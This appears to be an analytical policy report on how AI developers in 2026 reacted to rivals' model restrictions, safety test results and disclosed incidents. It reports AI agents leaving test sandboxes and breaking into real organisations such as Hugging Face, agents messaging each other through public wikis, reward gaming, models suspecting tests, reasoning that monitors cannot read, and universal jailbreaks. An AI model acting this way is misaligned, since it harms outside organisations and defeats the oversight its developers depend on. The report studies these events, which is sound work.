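The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

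These results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance, but not its claim about operating systems and browsers. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

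In May the institute published results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also became the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise ranking. Two equally capable models with nine successes between them would split those successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37 percent of the time.

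AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that both models were well ahead of the institute's earlier trend, in which the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Two companies therefore reached similar ability within weeks of each other, too soon for either to have copied the other's model.

### GPT-5.5, sixteen days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates the model High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, but below Critical. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had it look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, with a large computing budget. The model found some promising leads but never produced a complete working attack on its own.

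Anthropic had cited this ability as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview. By that standard, OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 without dismissing the warning, because GPT-5.5 did not appear to have the ability. OpenAI had not used this test for GPT-5.4, so it may have added the test in response to Anthropic's announcement. But OpenAI's framework had defined Critical in similar terms since 2025, and a more capable model would have needed a harder test anyway.

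The two models performed more similarly on poorly defended networks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, the UK institute had recorded 1 success in 10 attempts, compared with the 3 it reported in May. The difference could easily be due to chance, since a model with a 30 percent success rate will succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 percent of the time. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, found that the model would give significant help to novice and moderately skilled hackers.

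OpenAI relied on safeguards to control that risk. GPT-5.5 refuses dangerous hacking requests from ordinary users, while security professionals can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works on any such request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Rivals could therefore see that OpenAI had launched the model and that its safeguards had failed in testing, and they had OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards now worked.

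OpenAI referred to Mythos only indirectly in its cybersecurity results, noting that the record on the 32-step network was 3 successes in 10. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview does not appear to have prompted the release of GPT-5.5. SecureBio, the nonprofit that had also tested gpt-oss, was already testing pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on 2 April, five days before the announcement.

### What the release example predicts

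In the release example, if one developer visibly holds back a model, every later developer does the same, because even a developer whose own model passes its test is still below the 9:1 odds it needs to launch. By this reasoning, if GPT-5.5 had been at the same level as Mythos Preview, OpenAI should have held it back.

A rival that doubts the warning should react less strongly to it. Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach fear-based marketing and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million. The table shows how much doubt would justify a launch.

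| Chance that Anthropic would have restricted the model whatever its tests found | Odds before the rival's own test | If its test is a pass | If its test is a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3:1 | 4:1, hold | 0.4:1, hold |
| 25 percent | 2.2:1 | 6.5:1, hold | 0.7:1, hold |
| 50 percent | 2.9:1 | 8.6:1, hold | 1:1, hold |
| 75 percent | 3.5:1 | 10.4:1, launch | 1.2:1, hold |
| Certain | 4:1 | 12:1, launch | 1.3:1, hold |

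A rival whose model has passed its test should launch only if it thinks this chance is above 5 in 9 (about 56 percent). That much suspicion would have been hard to defend after the UK institute's results, though Altman may well have felt it. Competitive pressure could also have led a rival to launch without any suspicion, since a developer that required odds of only 4:1 would launch after a pass even if it fully believed Anthropic.

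Anthropic also made a launch more rewarding for its competitors by keeping Mythos Preview off the market. Transformer thought GPT-5.5 was probably the best publicly available model, which might not have been true if anyone could have bought Mythos. In the race models, competitors can respond to a rival's restraint by launching.

The simplest explanation for the launch is still that OpenAI's tests put GPT-5.5 below the level that worried Anthropic. OpenAI had probably also planned the release before it heard the warning. It could also have learned from Anthropic's restraint, but neither explanation requires that.

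### Fable 5 and the export-control order

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic also kept selling Claude Opus 4.8 on its existing terms, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so customers who disliked the new safeguards could avoid them.

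GPT-5.5 had then been public for 47 days, and Anthropic's new arrangement looked much like OpenAI's, with a guarded model for everyone and a less restricted one for vetted users. Anthropic may have taken some reassurance from GPT-5.5, or felt pressure to match it. But Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted users to have models of this class and was working on the safeguards those models would need. Given that plan, one would expect the release even without a competitor.

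Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the order reportedly followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. Amazon was a Glasswing partner as well as a competitor, and in this case it produced evidence about a rival's model by testing it instead of drawing conclusions from its launch.

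Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other publicly available models did. This marginal-risk argument is the clearest case in this sequence of a developer using rivals' releases to defend its own safeguards. However, Anthropic made the argument after the release, in response to the government, so it doesn't show that rivals' models influenced the decision to launch. The argument would have been much weaker in April, when Anthropic was describing Mythos Preview as far ahead of earlier models.

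The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

### GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but at first offered it only to a small group of partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. The government had asked it to delay a wider release, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default.

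OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, with safeguards adapted to each. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the UK institute had again found universal jailbreaks, this time "within hours", and OpenAI again said it had fixed them before the launch.

OpenAI had said in June that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, according to a Cyprus Mail report that draws on Reuters. If so, OpenAI was now selling the public a model that matched, on one measure, one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly three months earlier. OpenAI offered the comparison as a sign of its model's strength. In the same month, the Chinese security company 360 announced a tool that it said was equivalent to Mythos. Both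 companies treated the restricted model as a target to reach, much as the race models would predict when competitors can see how capable the leader is.

Grok 4.5 became public in the same week. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops it, announced the release the day after OpenAI announced its own. Grok 4.5's safeguards are hard to assess because SpaceXAI published little about them. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by not publishing a transparency report with the model. Meta also introduced Muse Spark 1.1 that week.

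Nobody can train a model in a day, so Musk could at most have chosen when to announce Grok 4.5, even though the timing looks like a fast-follow release. Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 were comparable to Claude and GPT models from earlier in the year, so Anthropic's April warning may not have applied to them. Without a published test result, Grok 4.5's release, like Kimi K3's, gave other developers little evidence about safety.

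### Whose influence shows

The two clearest pauses after April were responses to the US government. Anthropic suspended its models because of a government order, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because of a government request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely thirteen days after the preview, once the Trump administration had reportedly approved the release. The Center for AI Safety said in its newsletter that it expected such involvement to become normal for frontier releases. When several companies delay releases because they expect trouble with the same government, they are herding even if they learn nothing from one another.

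Each company's own tests explain several other decisions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when it had no comparable release to follow, and OpenAI used its own results to justify rating GPT-5.5 High but not Critical. Because OpenAI was already treating earlier models as High, that rating meant GPT-5.5 needed stronger safeguards but did not require a new kind of decision.

The effect of Anthropic's restraint on its rivals is much harder to find. OpenAI expanded its safeguards for GPT-5.5, but it attributed this to the model's greater capabilities. It has not published the risk estimates that could show whether Anthropic's warning influenced its assessment. Rivals that used Mythos Preview through Glasswing may have learned more than OpenAI, because they could test the model themselves. It is not public whether their security teams shared their findings with the people who decide on model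 releases.

Restricted release did spread, at least for versions built for hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2, the version available late that month, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but is offered only to vetted organisations. Anthropic had also invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries to join Glasswing. But OpenAI already had a vetting programme when it launched GPT-5.5, so it may not have copied the idea from Anthropic.

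Anthropic's restriction therefore did not set off a cascade of developers withholding their models. It did delay public access to Anthropic's own model, giving defenders nine weeks to use Mythos Preview to find flaws before Fable 5 came out. The UK institute's results suggest that defenders' head start on poorly defended networks may have been shorter. If attackers could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, it was perhaps only the sixteen days before that model became public.

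### If Anthropic had given no reasons

Without an explanation, rivals might not have recognised the restriction as a hold. Developers often give partners early access, as OpenAI did with nearly 200 partners for GPT-5.5. Rivals might have thought that the model was not ready, or that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve it more widely. According to the table, they would have launched after a passed test if they had put the chance of such an innocent explanation above 56 percent.

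If Anthropic had given no reason, a rival that suspected a failed safety test would not have known whether the concern was hacking, biological weapons or the model disobeying instructions, so it could not have checked its own model for the same fault. In the release example, that rival would hold its model back even after the model passed its own test, perhaps needlessly. Because Anthropic gave its reason, OpenAI could test GPT-5.5 for the ability in question. A published reason can therefore make it sensible for some rivals to launch sooner, while giving a rival whose model has the same fault more reason to wait.

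OpenAI would probably have launched GPT-5.5 in April either way, since it was already preparing the release and its framework called for this kind of test. Anthropic's published reasons may have mattered more to governments. According to Transformer, central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that they were at a disadvantage without Mythos. A jailbreak reportedly triggered the June order, so the US government might have acted even if Anthropic had said nothing in April, but officials would have been less likely to know what a successful jailbreak could unlock.

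Restricting the model without explanation would also have had an advantage, because it would have given OpenAI and 360 less to measure themselves against. Every competitor learned from Anthropic's announcement that an AI model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software by itself, and saw how much attention such a model would attract. The advantage of saying nothing would probably not have lasted long, because GPT-5.5 was only weeks away and the UK institute already expected other developers to reach similar capabilities.

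## The disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's warning in April had been about what a model could do, but this attack had happened and the victim confirmed it. That kind of disclosure should influence rivals most. Within about two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each acknowledged that their own models had broken into real organisations during tests. The companies' next actions show how much one public disclosure can influence developers, although other events that summer may also have affected them.

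### How the news spread

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not yet know whose model it was. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

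OpenAI could have known much earlier that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what the team's observation meant, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

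Anthropic responded within two days. On 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching the records of 141,006 old test runs. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

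All three incidents happened in test environments run for Anthropic by Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.5. Both companies wrongly believed the models had no internet access. Because several developers used Irregular, a mistake that one of them found was likely to matter to the others. An Irregular spokesperson said the company notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

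The other cases became public more slowly. On 5 August, Meta confirmed a report by the news site The Information that one of its models had broken into another company during a test by Irregular, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed a case from Irregular's tests the same day. Google said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. It then confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

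Google argued that it did not need to disclose the incidents because the model did no harm and stopped each time it identified the systems as real. It compared them to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were still exceeding their bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

Google's silence was misleading until September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it had been one of the only AI labs not to disclose such a lapse. Rivals could reasonably have taken that as a good sign about Gemini. Suppose a rival thought there was an even chance that any given developer had had such an incident. Silence would rule out an incident if developers always disclosed them, but would lower the chance only to one in three if they disclosed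 half.

### Whose records the news reopened

Anthropic is the only developer that clearly says it re-examined its old records because of a rival's disclosure. It says so in its July post and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If his criticism is right, it also suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents it would otherwise have missed.

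OpenAI also reviewed its records, but in response to its own incident. Google learned of its case from Irregular, which alerted it after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular but did not explain how the case was discovered.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

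Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the evidence. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later altered what the models saw, reran them, and concluded that they had been biased towards that belief and reckless in pursuing their task. It now thinks it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations. The first interpretation was more comfortable for a company about to launch new models.

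Unlike the developers in the release example, Anthropic did not know its own result, although the evidence had been in its files since January. This can be explained by Anthropic's usual practice, which it says was to review only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. An information cascade can also lead developers to gather less evidence of their own, but there is no sign that Anthropic checked fewer transcripts because rivals had launched. At OpenAI, one team had the evidence but did not get it to the right people, much as warnings inside UBS failed to reach the right people.

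Outsiders found some of what OpenAI had not disclosed. Willison's (2026) running list of such incidents includes two September reports by a group of independent researchers. One described OpenAI agents exchanging messages through public wikis, and the other described a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its logs and confirmed in October that OpenAI's agents had been active on its sites too.

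The UK's AI Security Institute still deliberately gave models internet access in cybersecurity tests it ran between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned activity on the live internet across 122 attempts, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attempts against real people and organisations failed, and the institute published the results a week later.

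### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, mainly testing and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. They described most of these pauses in their posts of 26 and 31 August, and Axios reported some of OpenAI's on 18 August.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity evaluations | From 23 July, "briefly" |
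| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | From 23 July until some time before 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some of it still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
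| OpenAI | Many research projects on Astra and cybersecurity | Until each met a stricter security standard |

*Path to Astra* reports that Anthropic's outside evaluations stopped for at most 39 days and that OpenAI restarted its largest run 38 days after disclosing its responsibility for the intrusion. OpenAI wrote that its pause led to significant cost and delays to its research, and both companies moved staff to security work.

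It is fairly clear that a rival's disclosure led Anthropic to look at its own evidence, and that this evidence led it to stop. This is the best example in the AI releases of 2025 and 2026 of a public disclosure making another developer act on evidence it already had. OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret. It told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it had first paused some work because of its tests of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI would probably have slowed parts of the Astra project even without the intrusion.

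On 14 August Anthropic published a report that raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered the period up to 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, so the disclosure probably did not prompt the change.

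### The launches and cancellations of September

Other developers kept releasing models throughout. DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash around the end of July, about ten days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users on 1 September, the day after it described its pauses. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity the same day and began selling the model to selected customers on 3 September, limiting the most advanced hacking features to vetted users. Rediff reports that OpenAI had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections, and that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash at about the same time.

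Some researchers doubted that OpenAI had learned from the events of July. According to press reports, Astra does more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the intrusion, said that the investigation had relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning, and he called the change the worst development for AI safety and security so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused and overstated the change. He conceded that monitoring models by reading their reasoning was fragile and becoming less reliable.

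On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper versions of Astra. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* points out that the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown days earlier. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had done better on its alignment tests than any of its earlier models. But the model often suspected that it was being tested, which the company admitted makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

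By 25 September, OpenAI had paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with outside tools. This pause was broader than the summer ones. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI did not set an end date, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

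OpenAI then scrapped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, as the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. According to a Reuters summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

It is unclear when the September pause ended. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November, but it may have trained that model earlier. Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 by late November. If OpenAI's decision to shelve its model made Anthropic hold anything back, the delay did not last long.

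### How far the news went

In the release example, news with a likelihood ratio above 4/3 makes developers act on their own failed tests again, and news with a ratio above 12 stops every launch. The news from July seems to have fallen between these two thresholds. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this well. Its developer held it back after a failed test, a few days after a close rival had launched a new model, while models that did better in testing went on sale.

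Developers were already acting on bad results before July, which weakens this reading. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, and it restricted the model in April. In the spring it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged problems in more than a tenth of them. It has also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. If there was no information cascade, the disclosure could not have broken one, and OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra anyway.

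The news probably affected launches less than tests because it was mostly about tests. The models involved were running without the safeguards that developers add to released versions. OpenAI later found that the setup it uses for ordinary customers could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards on its public Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. A rival could therefore treat the news as strong evidence against running such tests carelessly but only weak evidence against selling a model with safeguards. Casar complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim while the company withheld the logs.

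Anthropic had worrying evidence about models already in use. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The company called these rates concerning but cautioned that they might not carry over to real use. It published them without withdrawing any of the models.

Competition could also have hidden the strength of the news. If competitive pressure makes a developer willing to launch at even odds, then after two launches and a pass on its own test, only news with a ratio above 108, instead of 12, would stop it. The news could therefore have been strong even though it did not stop these companies from launching in September.

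Counting the incidents separately would exaggerate the evidence. Suppose the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had a ratio of 3. If they were independent, their combined ratio would be 81, enough to stop every launch. But the last three followed from mistakes in Irregular's tests. If those three count as one disclosure, the combined ratio is 9, and developers should still launch after a passed test and hold after a failed one. The right ratio is probably between 9 and 81, because those mistakes explain how the models reached the internet but not what they did there. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while Gemini, by Google's account, stopped.

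The checking lasted longer than the pauses. On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed cases of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic said in September that it would set up a regular process with clear criteria for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour.

### Lawsuits, Congress and investors

Fear of legal trouble explains some of the disclosures. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, so keeping quiet would have been a large risk for OpenAI. Once Anthropic had told the affected organisations, it could not expect the story to stay private. But no victim had complained when Anthropic began its search. It may have worried that OpenAI's announcement would prompt victims to investigate, although two days is very little time to work that out. Google told the affected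 companies and the authorities but said nothing in public, which suggests that the law did not force developers to publish.

Casar first wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, after it had paused its evaluations and published its findings. On 2 September he asked whether the company would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished its review. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September without waiting. The review could not have been finished by then, since the agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks and was still only a plan on 31 August. Political pressure may have made the later accounts fuller, but it did not delay the launch. The government had far more effect in June, when its order forced Anthropic to suspend two models.

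Planned share sales could explain both the openness and the launches. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic expected to go public within weeks of launching Opus 5.5. A company about to go public has good reason to disclose an incident before investors find out some other way, and to show that it can still release competitive products. OpenAI had postponed its own share sale until 2027, which may have made it easier to cancel a release. But OpenAI had also had the worst incident, which could equally explain its greater caution in late September.

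The race models also explain why Anthropic kept releasing AI models that summer while it sought coordination across the industry. In its August post, the company distinguished this coordination, which it wanted other companies and governments to join, from a company's own choice to put safety ahead of speed.

### "Hoaxes"

According to the Straits Times, President Trump mocked the calls for a slowdown that followed the incidents and described such warnings as "hoaxes". Others had suspected from the start that the intrusion was a publicity exercise. One commentary that Willison linked to in July asked whether it was the first known runaway AI agent or a very bad marketing stunt.

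This kind of doubt should matter most when a warning depends on one company's word, but nobody had to trust OpenAI to believe that the attack took place. Hugging Face described the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models, and few companies want to tell customers that somebody has broken into their systems. METR and Redwood Research also published their own analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, at OpenAI's request, this analysis covered only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the missed warning in May.

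A rival could reasonably believe everything the companies reported about July and still discount their executives' calls for a slowdown. Amodei and Altman asked for restraint, and days later their companies launched new models within hours of each other. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, attacked the executives from the opposite side to Trump, arguing that neither company had acted responsibly since the intrusion.

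The errors in the developers' first accounts were mostly omissions, not the exaggerations some people suspected. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and outside researchers later reported an attack on RubyGems that OpenAI had not disclosed. Anthropic reported three incidents and then found a fourth, while Google at first reported none. A developer that discounted these accounts as hype would have underestimated both the incidents they described and the number they left out.

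Trump's remarks probably affected incentives more than beliefs. A president who calls the warnings hoaxes is unlikely to order every developer to stop at once, so any company that pauses has to expect its competitors to continue. OpenAI complained of this disadvantage in November.

The companies kept reporting incidents after his remarks. In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer explained to the Australian parliament how the company had tightened its monitoring after a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted forms on other organisations' websites. The forms included 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes.

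## Government testing as a way to pool developers' evidence

Developers learned about one another's break-ins in 2026 from press statements, news reports and a shared contractor, sometimes months late. A body that tests several developers' models could tell them sooner. It could also record evidence that developers never announce, such as a failed test before a launch that went ahead anyway. The American and British governments already have bodies that test frontier models, and some developers have begun to share information directly.

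### What a shared record would change

In the extreme version of the release example, two passes lead the next eight developers to launch despite their own failed tests. If every developer instead sent its result to a testing body that told the next developer the total so far, the third developer would still launch, because two passes and one fail leave the odds at 12:1. But the fourth would start from 12:1 instead of 36:1, because the total would include the third developer's fail. Its own failed test would lower the odds to 4:1, so it would not launch. Neither would the six after it, which reduces the number of developers launching against their own test results from eight to one.

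Pooling works better still if nobody launches until several developers have tested. With five independent tests, three passes and two fails put the odds of a good launch at 12:1, so a simple majority justifies launching. The table compares this with the other ways of deciding, again counting a good launch as a gain of 1 and a bad one as a loss of 9.

| What the decision rests on | Passes needed | Launches at safe levels | Launches at unsafe levels | Average gain |
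|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's own test | 1 | 75 percent | 25 percent | 0.15 |
| A long queue of visible launches and holds | Varies | 69 percent | 8 percent | 0.42 |
| Three pooled tests | 2 | 84 percent | 16 percent | 0.39 |
| Five pooled tests | 3 | 90 percent | 10 percent | 0.53 |
| Five pooled tests, stricter rule | 4 | 63 percent | 2 percent | 0.48 |
| Nine pooled tests | 5 | 95 percent | 5 percent | 0.67 |

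Five pooled tests lead to slightly more launches at unsafe levels than the cascade does, but they also allow launches at safe levels that a cascade leaves unused because one early failed test can stop every developer. The stricter rule prevents almost all unsafe launches but gives up more than a third of the safe levels. Anyone who thinks a bad launch does more than 12 times as much harm as a good one does good should prefer it.

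Three pooled tests do slightly worse than the queue, because later developers in a queue go on testing when the first two results disagree, while a pool of three has to decide from three results. Only a handful of companies reach a new capability level at about the same time, so a testing body would often have to ask for more tests when the results were close.

The testing body's own test would help most when a developer is the first to reach a level, because there are no earlier developers' results to pool. If that test is right 90 percent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as two developers' passes combined. The first developer would then launch at 10 percent of unsafe levels instead of 25 percent.

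### Five results from one test

These figures assume independent tests. If five developers run the same evaluation suite on similar models, they will get much the same result, and five passes will provide about as much evidence as one. A testing body that treated the five passes as independent would put the odds at 972:1 when they should be 12:1. Investors before 2008 made a similar mistake when they counted several banks' purchases as separate endorsements, although all the banks had relied on one credit rating.

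Developers can also run different tests that share a blind spot. Suppose one unsafe level in ten is dangerous in a way nobody has thought to test for, so tests are as likely to pass there as at a safe level. Nine pooled tests then lead to launches at 14 percent of unsafe levels instead of 5 percent. Even with unlimited passes, the odds of safety cannot exceed 40:1. If more than four in nine unsafe levels were dangerous in this way, no number of passes would bring the odds to 9:1.

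Shared blind spots are likely in a field this young. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attribute it to the pace of technical change. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Earlier tests of flight-booking agents checked only whether the agent had made the right booking, so it could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass.

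A testing body should therefore learn more by running a different kind of test than by repeating a familiar one. Running the same test on every model lets it compare companies fairly, but any flaw in that test then affects all its judgements.

### What the government testers see

The UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recounts that some developers promised the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The institute used this kind of access to test GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, and it publishes some of its results, which rivals can read.

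The American equivalent is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, and it planned to give each company feedback on its own models. Rivals could learn a good deal from the centre's published assessments of Chinese models, but those models are open-weight, so anyone can test them. The centre could add most by reporting on its tests of models that rivals cannot test themselves.

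President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* created a separate process on 2 June 2026. The order directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities within 60 days and set a threshold for what it calls a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

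The order allows some pooling, because the agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and the order doesn't specify whether a company could learn how a rival's model scored. The benchmark covers only hacking, so it would not help developers pool evidence about biological weapons or about models that escape their developers' control.

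The government had finalised the voluntary framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Developers that take part may know the terms, but outsiders cannot tell what a completed review means.

Access before release also misses failed models, because developers have no reason to hand over a model they have shelved. A tester that sees only the submitted models will then overestimate how safe the capability level is, just as rivals do when they can't see that other developers have held models back. Developers may ask the government to assess models still under development, which would help, but the order doesn't require them to report the ones they abandon.

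### A tester in difficulty

By November the American centre was poorly placed to pool developers' evidence. According to the Associated Press, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

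The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the order changed little else, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

CAISSI is still doing some work. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, describes ten voluntary practices that CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published on 16 October for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls, and a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Reporting near misses is voluntary, but a shared record of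 them would be useful because they are more common than disasters and a developer could otherwise treat each one as a fluke.

### The September accord and the evaluators inside companies

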